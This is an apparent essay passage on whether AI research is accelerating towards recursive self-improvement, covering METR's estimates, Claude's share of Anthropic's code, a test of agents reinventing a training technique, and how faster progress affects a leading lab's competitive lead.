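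Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses the November assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. According to SmarterX, Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Since code output has grown much more than the rate of progress, something other than code now determines the pace, probably the chips for experiments and the judgement about which ones to run.

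Other evidence suggests that AI agents still fall well short of automating AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved at most 15% of its gain, in experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. These are early results from a single technique, and an agent that can't invent a method can still speed up the people who do. AISI also notes that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

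Faster research protects a leader only if its rivals don't speed up as much. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on Epoch AI's index and every developer gains 14 points a year, so the lead is about seven months. If the rate of progress doubles for everyone, the same 8 points amount to three and a half months, and the leader has half as long to recover its costs. If only the leader's rate doubles, the gap grows to 22 points within a year.

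So far the leaders seem to be speeding up together. In April 2026 OpenAI's best model on the index was about 3 points ahead of Anthropic's, and by October they were level. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up, since its best score rose by about 3 points between February and August 2025, well below the industry's trend, and by about 11 in the following eight months.

Rivals can buy access to a leader's released models, use them for their own research and train on the models' answers. A lab that wants its lead to compound would therefore have to withhold its best model, as labs already do with some models. But an unreleased model brings in no revenue for the next $1 billion training run. The lab would have to fund its research by selling access to older models, whose prices are falling, or persuade investors to wait longer for a return.
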